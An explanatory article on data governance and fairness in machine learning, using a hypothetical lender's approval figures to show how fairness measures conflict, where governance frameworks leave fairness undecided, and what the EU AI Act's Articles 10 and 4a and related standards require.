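# Data governance for fair machine learning

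## Data governance, fairness in machine learning, and the gap between them

Data governance is the system of decision rights, duties and rules for an organisation's data. Companies took it up in the 2000s, mainly because they wanted a single reliable version of their own figures and because laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on corporate accounts, made them accountable for those figures. Organisations can now also use the same records to train machine learning models, which are programs that pick up patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. These models can help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning study whether such decisions put some groups of people at an unjustified disadvantage, and how to measure and reduce it.

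Data governance sets the rules for data management, which is the daily work of collecting, storing, cleaning, joining, protecting and deleting data. *Designing Data Governance* (Khatri and Brown, 2010) illustrates the difference with data quality. Deciding who has the right to set the quality standard is governance, while working out the metrics is management. Similarly, an engineer who removes duplicate records is managing data, under the governance of the committee that gave the engineer authority to decide what counts as a duplicate. The difference matters for fairness because a team can manage data very well even when no one in the organization has the authority to decide what a fair result would be.

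### The five decision domains

Khatri and Brown adapted their framework from an earlier one for governing information technology. Their framework divides decisions about data into five domains. For each domain, it lists questions and some roles that might be responsible for answering them.

| Domain | What the organisation decides | Who might decide | Where authority might sit |
|---|---|---|---|
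| Principles | What the business uses data for; how people should treat data as an asset; when to share and reuse it; how regulation affects its use | Data owners, data stewards, a company-wide data council | At the centre, with senior executives |
| Quality | Standards of accuracy, timeliness, completeness and credibility; how to communicate and evaluate them | Data owners, subject experts, quality managers | In the business units |
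| Metadata | How to document what the data means, define it consistently and keep the descriptions current | Data architects and modellers | Shared evenly between the two |
| Access | What the data is worth; who may use it and how; how to assess risk, audit compliance and recover from loss | Data owners, security officers | With a central specialist whom the business units advise |
| Lifecycle | How to inventory data; how to define, produce, retain and retire it; how the law affects retention | Data architects, information chain managers | With a central specialist whom the business units advise |

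The order is deliberate, because principles determine the intended uses of data, which in turn determine how good the data has to be. Quality standards then shape the metadata (data about data, such as the definition of a column or the name of whoever last changed it) and the rules of access. Lifecycle decisions turn the principles into storage and deletion schedules. In this scheme, quality is always relative to a purpose. Khatri and Brown give the example of a list of physicians' names, addresses and telephone numbers that is 85% accurate. That is good enough for an insurer looking for customers but unacceptable for a company that has to warn prescribers about a drug recall.

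The last column of the table shows one possible arrangement, which Khatri and Brown give as an illustration. Other organisations may divide authority differently. At a large insurance company they studied, a committee on enterprise architecture governed access. The framework is a design aid drawn from such field research, and Khatri and Brown did not test whether organisations that adopt it do better.

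Four properties of data recur in this literature, and each has a fairly exact meaning. Data has accessibility when the people and systems entitled to use it can find it and retrieve it in a usable form. It has consistency when the same fact carries the same value and the same meaning wherever it appears, so that two branches of a bank do not use one code for different kinds of employment. Integrity means that data stays whole and changes only when someone with authority changes it; Khatri and Brown separate physical integrity, which a power failure can destroy, from logical integrity, the soundness of the database's structure. Security is protection against unauthorised reading, unauthorised alteration and loss, so it takes in much of integrity. All four describe the condition of the data or its handling, and a file can have every one of them while recording an injustice perfectly. (The FAIR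 principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, are not about fairness between people either.)

### How a model learns from a lender's records

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 past loan applications. Loan officers decided each one, and the lender now wants a model to make these decisions. The applicants fall into two groups.

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
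|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 60% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 | 56% |

Each application becomes a record in two parts. The features, x, are what the lender knew about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and years in work. The label, y, is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict: here the officer's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Training starts from a formula f whose internal numbers, its parameters, are more or less arbitrary. The formula turns the features of a record into a score between 0 and 1, and a loss function converts the distance between score and label into a penalty. The training program then adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average penalty over all the records,

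(1/10,000) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and repeats the adjustment until the average stops falling. To get from a score to a decision, the lender picks a threshold, say 0.5, and approves every applicant who scores above it.

Nothing in that sum refers to fairness, and two of its features work against fairness. First, it counts every disagreement with the loan officers as an error, whatever the officers' reasons were. If they turned away sound applicants from group B, the sum penalises a model that would have accepted those applicants. Janssen, Brous and colleagues similarly warn in *Data governance*, a 2020 article on organising data for trustworthy AI, that a model trained on historical data will reproduce the mistakes and bias in that data. Second, group A supplies 8,000 of the 10,000 terms, and every applicant counts equally, so a pattern that suits group A and misjudges group B can still lower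 the average.

### Three measures of fairness and why they conflict

Three definitions of fairness are the most common for judging a model already in use. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 when the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant merits approval, S is the applicant's score, and G is the applicant's group.

Demographic parity is the condition that the model approves applicants at the same rate in each group:

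P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who merit approval and requires that they receive it at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Calibration concerns what a score means. Of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% should merit approval, in group A and in group B alike, and so on for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

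For a model that returns only yes or no, the relevant part of calibration is that a yes should be equally reliable in both groups, meaning that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) is the same for each.

There is a reasonable case for each of the three criteria, but in general a model cannot satisfy them all at once. Demographic parity does not rely on labels, which is an advantage when the labels are suspect, but it ignores any real difference between applicants. Equal opportunity protects deserving applicants but depends entirely on knowing who they are. Calibration suits a lender that has to trust its scores.

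The reason is a piece of counting. Consider the fraction of a group that both merits approval and gets it. There are two ways to work it out, and they must agree:

approval rate × share of approved applicants who merit it = base rate × share of deserving applicants who are approved

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Calibration, in its yes-or-no form, requires that the same share of approved people merit approval in every group, and equal opportunity requires that the same share of deserving people be approved. The base rate is the proportion of a group that merits approval. If base rates differ between groups, a model that approves at least some deserving people cannot meet all three conditions.

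The lender's figures show how large the trade-off is. The lender has no record of merit, only of the officers' decisions, so for now we use those decisions as a proxy for Y. The base rates are then 60% and 40%. The table compares three models that each approve 5,600 applicants in total.

| Model | Approval rate, A / B | Share of officer-approved applicants whom the model approves, A / B | Share of the model's approvals that match an officer's, A / B |
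|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers exactly | 60% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal approval rates, fewest disagreements with the officers | 56% / 56% | 93.3% / 100% | 100% / 71.4% |
| Equal approval rates and equal opportunity | 56% / 56% | 93.3% / 93.3% | 100% / 66.7% |

The model in the second row approves 4,480 people in group A and 1,120 in group B. Officers had approved 800 in group B, so at least 320 of the model's approvals in that group are people the officers refused. In the third row, equal opportunity is restored by rejecting about 53 of those 800 and approving as many others instead, which makes approvals in group B even less reliable.

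The first row is somewhat suspect because the officers' decisions are used both to train the model and to evaluate it. A model that copies those decisions satisfies equal opportunity and calibration perfectly. If the officers were prejudiced, the model reproduces their prejudice and still does perfectly on two of the three measures.

Finely graded scores allow a narrow exception, because calibration at every score does not determine the average score of the people approved in each group. All three conditions could still hold if those averages were in the same ratio as the base rates, for instance 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, but a lender should not count on its data meeting this condition. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, credit the general impossibility result to two 2017 papers, one by Chouldechova and one by Kleinberg and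 colleagues. They add that a system's designer must choose among the measures with little guidance.

### What the frameworks leave undecided

A choice that somebody must make, about what an organisation does with its records, looks like exactly the sort of thing data governance exists to assign. Dolata and colleagues found that it mostly does not. They had reviewed 310 articles on algorithmic fairness, and in the part of their analysis that deals with data they observed that governance frameworks are chiefly about investment and the value an organisation gets from its data. The frameworks rarely take up machine learning or the fairness of its results. Meanwhile many of the datasets that developers use for training began as documentation for some other purpose, with nobody thinking about fairness when they collected them. From this Dolata and colleagues drew four questions for research:

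1. Which data management practices produce fair data, or make existing data fair?
2. What would motivate organisations to follow those practices?
3. How can an organisation combine fairness with other properties it wants, such as consistency, integrity and security?
4. How can researchers who study AI for humane ends get access to existing data?

The diagnosis rests on less evidence about governance than the figure of 310 articles suggests. Those articles are about fairness, and Dolata and colleagues cite four works for the governance literature, the latest from 2011. It is therefore worth checking their claim directly against a governance framework. Khatri and Brown's is convenient because they wrote down its questions.

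Under data principles, the lender would name an owner for the application file and set a policy on reusing it. It would not have to decide whether past decisions are a proper basis for new ones, which fairness measure to adopt, or who adopts it. Fairness could come up only through Khatri and Brown's question about how regulation influences the uses of data. A lawyer could answer it by raising discrimination law or the duties that the EU AI Act places on credit scoring. Fairness would then be an outside constraint, applied only as far as the law requires.

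Checking data quality may catch some causes of unfair decisions, such as inaccurate data, but it can miss others. In this framework, data is accurate when the recorded value matches the actual one with respect to the intended use. The officers did refuse 1,200 people in group B, and the file correctly records 1,200 refusals. The label begins to look inaccurate only if someone declares that the intended use is to identify people who merit a loan, and the framework does not require anyone to declare this. Completeness has a different weakness, because an organisation can report it as an average. The lender could leave income blank in 500 records, all in group B, and truthfully report that the field is 95% complete, although the blanks would affect one in four of that group's applicants.

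The metadata domain already has most of the tools it needs. Khatri and Brown list a record's creator, its later modifications and its lineage (where the data came from and what people did to it) among the things worth documenting. But they do not require the entry that would matter here, a note that "approved" means an officer's judgement under the lending policy of the day and does not show whether the applicant would have repaid.

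When security officers control access to data, they assess threats to its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They look for harm to the data or to the organisation that holds it, so they can miss the harm to an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses, which involves no breach. An analyst who wants to compare approval rates needs group data, meaning information on who belongs to which protected group, but a cautious security officer will restrict access to it. The framework does not settle whether testing for unfairness is a good enough reason to grant access.

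Data lifecycle decisions can do harm that goes unnoticed. Khatri and Brown advise organisations to match storage to business use and keep its total cost down. A refused application brings in no payments and generates no further correspondence, so it is a natural candidate for early deletion. But without records of the 4,400 refusals, the lender cannot calculate an approval rate for any group. It would have only the 5,600 approvals, 14% of them from group B, and could not tell whether that share reflected who applied or whom the officers turned down.

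The diagnosis therefore holds for Khatri and Brown's framework, although a data council that wanted to could address fairness under any of the five domains. The framework gives the council no reason to do so, and an organisation could answer all of its questions without comparing one group with another.

### Whether later frameworks have closed the gap

Data governance principles do refer to fairness. The *Overview of data governance principles* from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, compares twelve sets of principles and marks equity and non-discrimination as present in nine and as implicit or context-dependent in the other three. But a lender that commits to non-discrimination still has to choose one of the models in the table above, and the principle is too general to determine which.

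Janssen and colleagues went further in 2020, defining data governance to cover the whole life of algorithms as well as data, which would include the lender's model. The first of their 13 principles is to evaluate data for quality and possible bias, and they also recommend checking a model's false positives and false negatives. Equal opportunity is measured using such errors, but Janssen and colleagues do not ask for them to be broken down by group and name no measure of fairness, so an organisation could follow all 13 principles without learning that its model's errors fell mainly on one group.

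*Data Governance Meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Bernardo, Mamede and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest check, comparing 16 frameworks published between 2010 and 2023. Fourteen of them include practices for setting a vision and strategy, and thirteen cover data ownership, but only one focuses on data ethics. That last count is probably too low, because the same article lists evaluating bias among the principles of Janssen and colleagues, and avoiding unfairness in a framework for small and medium-sized firms. Even if all three frameworks count as addressing fairness, they are only three of the 16. The article also concludes that none of the 16 offers any practice to support AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Janssen and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for AI.

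Bernardo and colleagues propose a framework with a separate domain for data ethics, which covers fairness, accountability and the ability to explain a model's results. They rightly call for well-defined indicators to monitor all three. However, their description of the domain does not define the indicator for fairness, and the difficulty starts with defining it.

Several formal standards cover parts of the subject. ISO/IEC (2026), the August revision of the general international standard on governing data, is written for company boards and their equivalents and covers the "effective, efficient and acceptable use of data". Only "acceptable" leaves obvious room for fairness. ISO/IEC (2025) provides a governance framework for the quality of data in machine learning, and ISO/IEC (2024), a separate technical specification, covers unwanted bias. A text on the AI Standards Hub, an online collection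 of AI standards, acknowledges that traditional data governance may have neglected the data quality requirements of machine learning. It lists 15 characteristics of data quality, including consistency, accessibility and confidentiality. Fairness is not on the list, but it appears later in the text as one of the grounds on which people may challenge a system's results.

The new textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also separates the two subjects. It covers data quality and lineage in the second chapter, and six definitions of fairness, with the impossibility result, in the sixth. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), a governance framework for training data, connects governance and fairness more directly. It concludes from earlier research that fairness depends on the composition and coverage of the training data (whether there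 are enough records of each relevant group), and argues that governance must therefore act on the mixture of data as well as on the model's outputs.

Other work still focuses on the older concerns. *Artificial Intelligence in Data Governance for Financial Decision-Making* (Choowan and Daovisan, 2025), a systematic review of the lender's industry, reports that the effectiveness of AI depends on the maturity of an organisation's data governance, a finding about value. The US standards institute, NIST (2024), set out plans for a guide to using its privacy, cybersecurity and AI risk frameworks together, but in mid-2026 this *Data Governance and Management Profile* still had no date for a first public draft. Legislation has not clearly filled the gap. Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that existing legal frameworks, including the EU AI Act, do not adequately capture how bias arises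 in data and spreads through a system.

A later framework may have made the problem harder in one respect. Janssen and colleagues advise organisations to collect as little sensitive data as possible, such as gender and race, because "data that is not collected cannot be misused or abused". They allow exceptions for purposes such as transparency and better decisions, but do not name testing for discrimination among them. The advice is sound for protecting privacy, but every group-level measure of fairness requires knowing which group each person belongs to. A lender that had followed the advice strictly would know its overall approval rate was 56%, but could not find out that it approved 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

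## Deciding who is responsible and which rules apply

The lender has three candidate models, but nobody has the authority to choose between them. The choice belongs to managers, because somebody has to be accountable for its consequences. Equal approval rates would mean lending to at least 320 people in group B whom the officers refused, and some of those loans may not be repaid. Copying the officers' decisions would mean refusing 60% of group B, perhaps for no good reason. A data scientist can work out both consequences but has no authority to decide how to weigh them against each other.

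The timing of the managers' choice also matters. In *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020) recommend that an organisation identify the protected groups and select its fairness criterion before it develops the model. Their framework is a synthesis of earlier research, but the lender's figures support the advice. The model that copies the officers fails only on approval rates, by 20 percentage points, while the one with equal approval rates and the fewest disagreements fails only on equal opportunity, by 6.7 points. A committee that sees these results before choosing a measure can pick one that passes the model it already prefers. It can do the same with the tolerance, the largest gap it will accept, since a gap of 6.7 points fails under a 5-point limit but passes under a 7-point limit.

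Someone also has to check the people who make these choices. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four separate responsibilities under the EU's code for general-purpose AI models: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The code concerns far larger systems than a credit model, but the lender could divide responsibility in the same way. The board's risk committee could take on oversight and the head of lending ownership, while the data and model teams provide support and monitoring and internal audit provides assurance. The table applies this division to the decisions that affect fairness, roughly in the order they arise.

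| Decision | Who decides | Who advises or checks | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is for and what its label means | Head of lending | Owner of the application file; legal team | The intended use; a note that "approved" means an officer's past decision |
| Which groups to compare | Head of compliance | Legal team; representatives of applicants | Each group, the reason for including it, and any group left out |
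| Fairness measure and tolerance | Board risk committee, on a proposal from the head of lending | Model team, which works out the consequences of each option | The measure, the limit, the rejected options and the date, all before training starts |
| Whether a dataset is fit for this use | Owner of the application file | Data team; model team | The version, the use, known gaps and an expiry date |
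| Who may see group data | Chief data officer | Data protection officer | Names, purpose and end date |
| Whether to release the model | Head of lending, with the written consent of the chief risk officer | Model team, which reports results by group for the whole lending process | Results against the limit; reasons for consent or refusal |
| Whether to suspend it after release | Chief risk officer, alone if necessary | Staff who monitor the model | The figure that triggered the suspension; conditions for restarting |
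| Whether people followed these rules | Internal audit | Nobody who took part in the earlier decisions | Findings, which go to the board risk committee |

The owner of the application file approves each use of it separately. The file may be good enough to forecast how many staff a branch needs but unfit to train a model. Each approval expires because circumstances change. Morse and colleagues likewise expect organisations to return to earlier phases when the data, goals or environment change.

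The chief risk officer's veto works only if silence counts as refusal and the officer's bonus does not depend on the volume of lending. The officer also needs resources, and cannot use the veto meaningfully without seeing results by group. The code requires providers to give staff, money, computing power and access to information to the people who hold its four responsibilities.

Applicants have a stake in the choice of measure, and some researchers would let the public make it through surveys or participatory design. Dolata and colleagues found that such studies barely consider the consequences of the choice, and that how a study samples the public can introduce its own bias. The lender should consult applicants but still needs a named person or committee to decide.

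### How checks fall between teams

Without such a table, the lender could go wrong even if everyone did their job. The data team runs its usual quality checks on the application file, finds the income field 95% complete and marks the file as approved. The model team takes this as approval for training, then builds a model that agrees with the officers in nine out of ten test cases and reports that figure. The legal team confirms that the lender may reuse the applications and that the model does not use ethnicity as an input, but assumes that the two technical teams have tested for bias. All three teams sign the release form in good faith, although nobody has compared 60% with 40%.

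The legal team's check on inputs may even have made things worse. Morse and colleagues call removing group membership from the data "fairness through unawareness" and say it is the simplest and most common approach. They think it is defensible only with strong evidence that the remaining features do not correlate with group membership, which they say is rarely, if ever, the case. If the legal team has the ethnicity column deleted, the model team also can no longer test for the problem.

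An auditor can often spot this kind of failure from the paperwork. The release form has a box for "bias review" but no room for the groups, the measure or the figures. The dataset approval doesn't specify a use. The fairness measure is dated later than the test results, and no one can remember anybody stopping a release. Morse and colleagues warn of "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. A tick box makes that easy. A quick check is to ask each team separately who compares approval rates by group. If the teams give different names, probably nobody does it.

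### What Article 10 requires

In the EU, the law will soon require much of this work. The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and places most of the duties on the provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. It will usually assess its own compliance as well. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, points out that most high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment need no external audit before use.

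Article 10 of the Act covers "data and data governance", a term the Act does not define. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, gives the current wording. The second paragraph requires governance and management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system and lists eight matters the practices must cover.

Point (a) covers the relevant design choices, which for the lender include using officers' decisions as the label rather than repayment. Point (b) covers how the organisation collected the data, where it came from and, if it is personal, the original purpose of collecting it. Applicants gave their details to get a loan, and the lender has to acknowledge that it now wants to use them for something else. Point (c) covers preparation, including labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Dropping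 incomplete applications would fall under this point, and if the lender dropped the 500 with blank incomes, it would remove a quarter of group B.

Point (d) covers the formulation of assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which Khatri and Brown's metadata rules lacked. The lender would have to write down whether it takes an officer's approval as evidence of merit, and somebody could then challenge that claim. Point (e) is an assessment of whether the data is available, sufficient and suitable, so the lender would have to ask whether 2,000 applications from group B are enough.

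Point (f) requires the provider to examine its data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Lending creates such a loop because the lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a model refuses group B too often, the lender also loses the repayment data that would show the mistake. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases. Point (h) covers gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and how the provider can address them.

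Article 10(3) requires datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission leaves out "to the best extent possible" in its summary, which is not legally binding, and says that datasets must be free of errors. On a natural reading, the phrase applies only to errors and completeness. Relevance has no qualifier, and representativeness has the vaguer "sufficiently".

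It is less clear how much the qualifier excuses. The lender could telephone the 500 applicants from group B whose incomes are missing, but that would be expensive, and the text does not specify whether expense is an excuse. The lender could not rely on the 95% figure for the whole file, however, because the same paragraph requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable, for the groups on whom the lender will use the system. The lender may combine several datasets to meet the standard, so records from another source could make up for a shortage in its own.

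Under the fourth paragraph, datasets must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system, as far as its purpose requires. For example, loan applications from city branches may be poor data for a system that assesses loans to farmers. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, for instance because experts wrote its rules by hand, these requirements apply only to its test data.

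Article 10 therefore covers far more than the older governance frameworks did. But it does not specify a fairness measure or a permissible gap, so a process that complied with it could produce any of the lender's three models.

### When the rules start to apply

The lender has until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set this date for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and anything written earlier is likely to give the original dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

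Models already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision does not specify whether retraining an unchanged design on newer records counts as a significant change, which matters to a lender that retrains every year. A lender could also gain the exemption by rushing a model into service in November 2027, before the rules apply. Discrimination law would still apply to that model, and the lender would have little excuse to delay testing it for bias, since Article 4a of the Act already permits the use of sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

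### What the standards add

The dates changed partly because standards were late. In the preamble to the regulation, the European Union acknowledges that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers want standards because words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave them unsure what the law requires. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the first AI Act standard to be cited. The EU cited that standard, on quality management systems, on 14 October 2026. It has not yet cited one for Article 10.

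Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists most of the relevant documents and their status in July 2026. The table adds IEEE 7003, from the engineers' association IEEE, and later news about the draft on bias.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | Published |
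| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression | Published as a technical specification |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Process for dealing with bias in algorithms | Published |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published; cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias in AI systems | Draft open for comment since October 2026 |

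Part 1 of the 5259 series supplies the vocabulary for data quality, and part 2 supplies the measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to its European catalogue entry, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". Part 4 describes the process, and its CEN/CENELEC entry mentions guidance on labelling training data. Part 5 covers governance and is for the governing body, which has to direct and oversee the work that the other parts describe. At the lender, it would therefore help the board risk committee most.

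ISO/IEC TS 12791 deals with bias directly and covers classification tasks such as the lender's choice between approving and refusing. However, *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of European standard-setting, notes that TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a full standard. IEEE 7003 focuses more on record-keeping. An organisation that follows it identifies who has a stake in the system, examines how the data represents them, and documents its decisions about bias over the system's life.

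The two European drafts correspond more closely to Article 10. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for prEN 18284, lists planned requirements for creating and managing datasets, along with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Such metrics could give "sufficiently representative" a testable meaning. Progress has been hard, though. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), convenor of the group writing both drafts, outlined them and appealed for more input, especially on the governance and life cycle of datasets. In the outline of the bias standard, the heading "Measures of bias" carries the note "help welcomed".

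The draft standard on bias has since changed. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for prEN 18283, says that the draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which on its own would let the lender decide which bias to object to. According to Napolitano, the draft itself is stricter. It requires providers to start from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, identify the groups at risk, and choose and justify a metric for each risk. The Charter's list includes property as well as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, so a lender, which can hardly avoid considering what applicants own, will have to explain how it does so. Providers must also set their tolerances before testing and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

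Napolitano adds that the draft puts the burden of proof on the system: a test has to show that it is acceptable. This matters a great deal for small groups. Suppose the lender sets aside a random fifth of each group's records for testing and allows a gap of 5 points in equal opportunity. The test set then contains 960 officer-approved applicants from group A and 160 from group B. If the model approves 900 of the 960 and 144 of the 160, the rates are 93.75% and 90%, and the gap is 3.75 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

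0.0375 ± 1.96 × √(0.9375 × 0.0625/960 + 0.9 × 0.1/160),

or from about −1 to 9 points. A lender that presumes the model fair until the data proves otherwise would release it. A lender that has to show a gap below 5 points could not, and would need more test records from group B.

Even so, the draft leaves the choice of metric to the provider, as Article 10 does. It acknowledges that the metrics conflict and requires the provider to justify its choice. Critics may have little time to change this. Under an exceptional procedure for AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, can skip the formal vote after a favourable consultation and leave comments for the next version. If they use it here, the first edition may look much like the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request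 of 27 November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

### Whether to regulate data or outcomes

Article 10 mostly regulates how organisations handle data. The work of Dolata and colleagues suggests an objection to that approach. They treat fairness as a property of complete decision processes, including the people and procedures around the algorithm, and argue that a system made of fair parts may still be unfair. If they are right, the law should require measuring how the whole system affects people, and let organisations handle their data as they like.

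Suppose the lender's process also includes a fraud filter that passes 80% of applicants in each group, and a new credit model that would approve 70% in each group. Both satisfy demographic parity. In group A, everyone the model would approve also passes the filter, so 70% get a loan. In group B, the filter stops only people the model would have approved, so 50% get one. The fraud team and the model team can each report equal treatment, and the 20-point gap appears only when someone compares final decisions.

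Outsiders have detected discrimination by looking at outcomes alone. Napolitano reports that the campaign group Global Witness found that, in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the listings targeted neither sex. Equality bodies in France and the Netherlands concluded that the system was discriminatory.

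But calculating those percentages requires a record of which applicants were women, as Dolata and colleagues acknowledge. The lender would also need records of its past refusals and a consistent definition of "approved". Even that would not be enough for some measures. To test equal opportunity against repayment, for example, the lender would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid, which it can't observe because it never lent to them.

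Tracing an unfair outcome to its cause takes still more information. If group B's approval rate fell from 40% to 30%, the data team might have started treating blank incomes as zero, the fraud filter might have changed, or different people might have applied. Each cause would need a different remedy. With lineage and dated versions of the data, the lender could run last year's applications through this year's process and see which change moved the figure. A regulator may be able to find discrimination without knowing the cause, but whoever repairs the system needs to know it.

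The reply defeats the proposal to drop rules on data, but it does not show that those rules are enough. EU law uses both approaches. Discrimination law can judge a practice by its effects, and the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Commission guidance on this monitoring is due by 2 September 2027. Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* offers a draft questionnaire for doing so.

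According to Napolitano, the bias draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. If the lender counted the credit model's decisions as the output, it could pass the required tests without discovering what the fraud filter did to group B. The decision table is stricter because the chief risk officer sees results for the whole lending process before consenting to a release. The model team can produce those results only if it knows which applicants belong to group B.

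## Obtaining data on group membership to detect unfairness

Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and the lender deletes ethnicity from the applications before training its model. Other fields still contain much of the same information. In the table below, 90% of group A live in the east of a city and 80% of group B live in the west. In both districts, officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so an applicant's address did not affect their decisions.

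| District | Group A | Group B | All applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 7,200 | 400 | 7,600 | 4,480 | 58.9% |
| West | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,120 | 46.7% |

A model whose only feature is the district would still favour the east. The usual loss functions are minimised when each applicant's score equals the approval rate in their district, about 0.59 in the east and 0.47 in the west. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves everyone in the east and nobody in the west. It therefore approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B, which widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 70.

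A realistic model would be less crude because it would also use income and debts, but those can carry information about ethnicity too. Deleting the address may only make the model rely more on income and debts. Without the ethnicity column, nobody at the lender could discover the 70-point gap.

### How much group data a test needs

The lender may think the law requires it to delete the column. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires data minimisation, which means that organisations may hold only the personal data they need for their purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities, apply the principle to a different kind of data collection, but use the same test of whether the information is necessary for the intended purpose.

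The answer depends on what the purpose is. Nobody needs an applicant's ethnicity to decide on a loan. Somebody does need it to find out whether the lender treats ethnic groups differently, and minimisation then limits how much the lender may collect. If a random sample of n applicants all state their ethnicity, the margin of error on the approval gap is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/0.8n + 0.4 × 0.6/0.2n),

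which comes to 5 points when n is about 2,300. For this test, the lender has no need to know the ethnicity of the other 7,700 applicants. It would need a larger sample to measure equal opportunity, because fewer applicants count towards it, or to study a group smaller than B.

*Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025), a technical paper from the accommodation company Airbnb, describes a related practice called "quantitative data minimization". Airbnb measures how much useful information remains after it anonymises its data, and sets minimum thresholds based on what the analysis needs.

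### What Article 4a permits

Using data on ethnicity raises a further legal problem because the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the lender can compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary rules. To compare ethnic groups, it needs an exception, and Article 4a of the AI Act provides one. This article replaced a narrower provision in Article 10 in July 2026. It rests on the public interest in detecting and correcting bias, so the lender does not need consent.

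The first paragraph of the article applies to providers of high-risk systems, including the lender as developer of its own credit model. It allows them to use special categories of data "exceptionally", as far as is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 requires them to look for. They must also meet six conditions and comply with the rest of the GDPR.

Condition (a) is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct bias effectively. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. If the lender generated them from a file without ethnicity, it could not use them to find out how officers treated ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the article either, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals sensitive information is itself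 sensitive.

Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The lender could keep ethnicity in a separate database that loan officers and marketing staff cannot query. Condition (c) adds strict access controls, a record of who had access, and duties of confidentiality.

Condition (d) bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This is easy to meet if the lender's own staff run the test, but it makes using an outside auditor difficult. The article does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether they include a contractor who works only on the lender's instructions.

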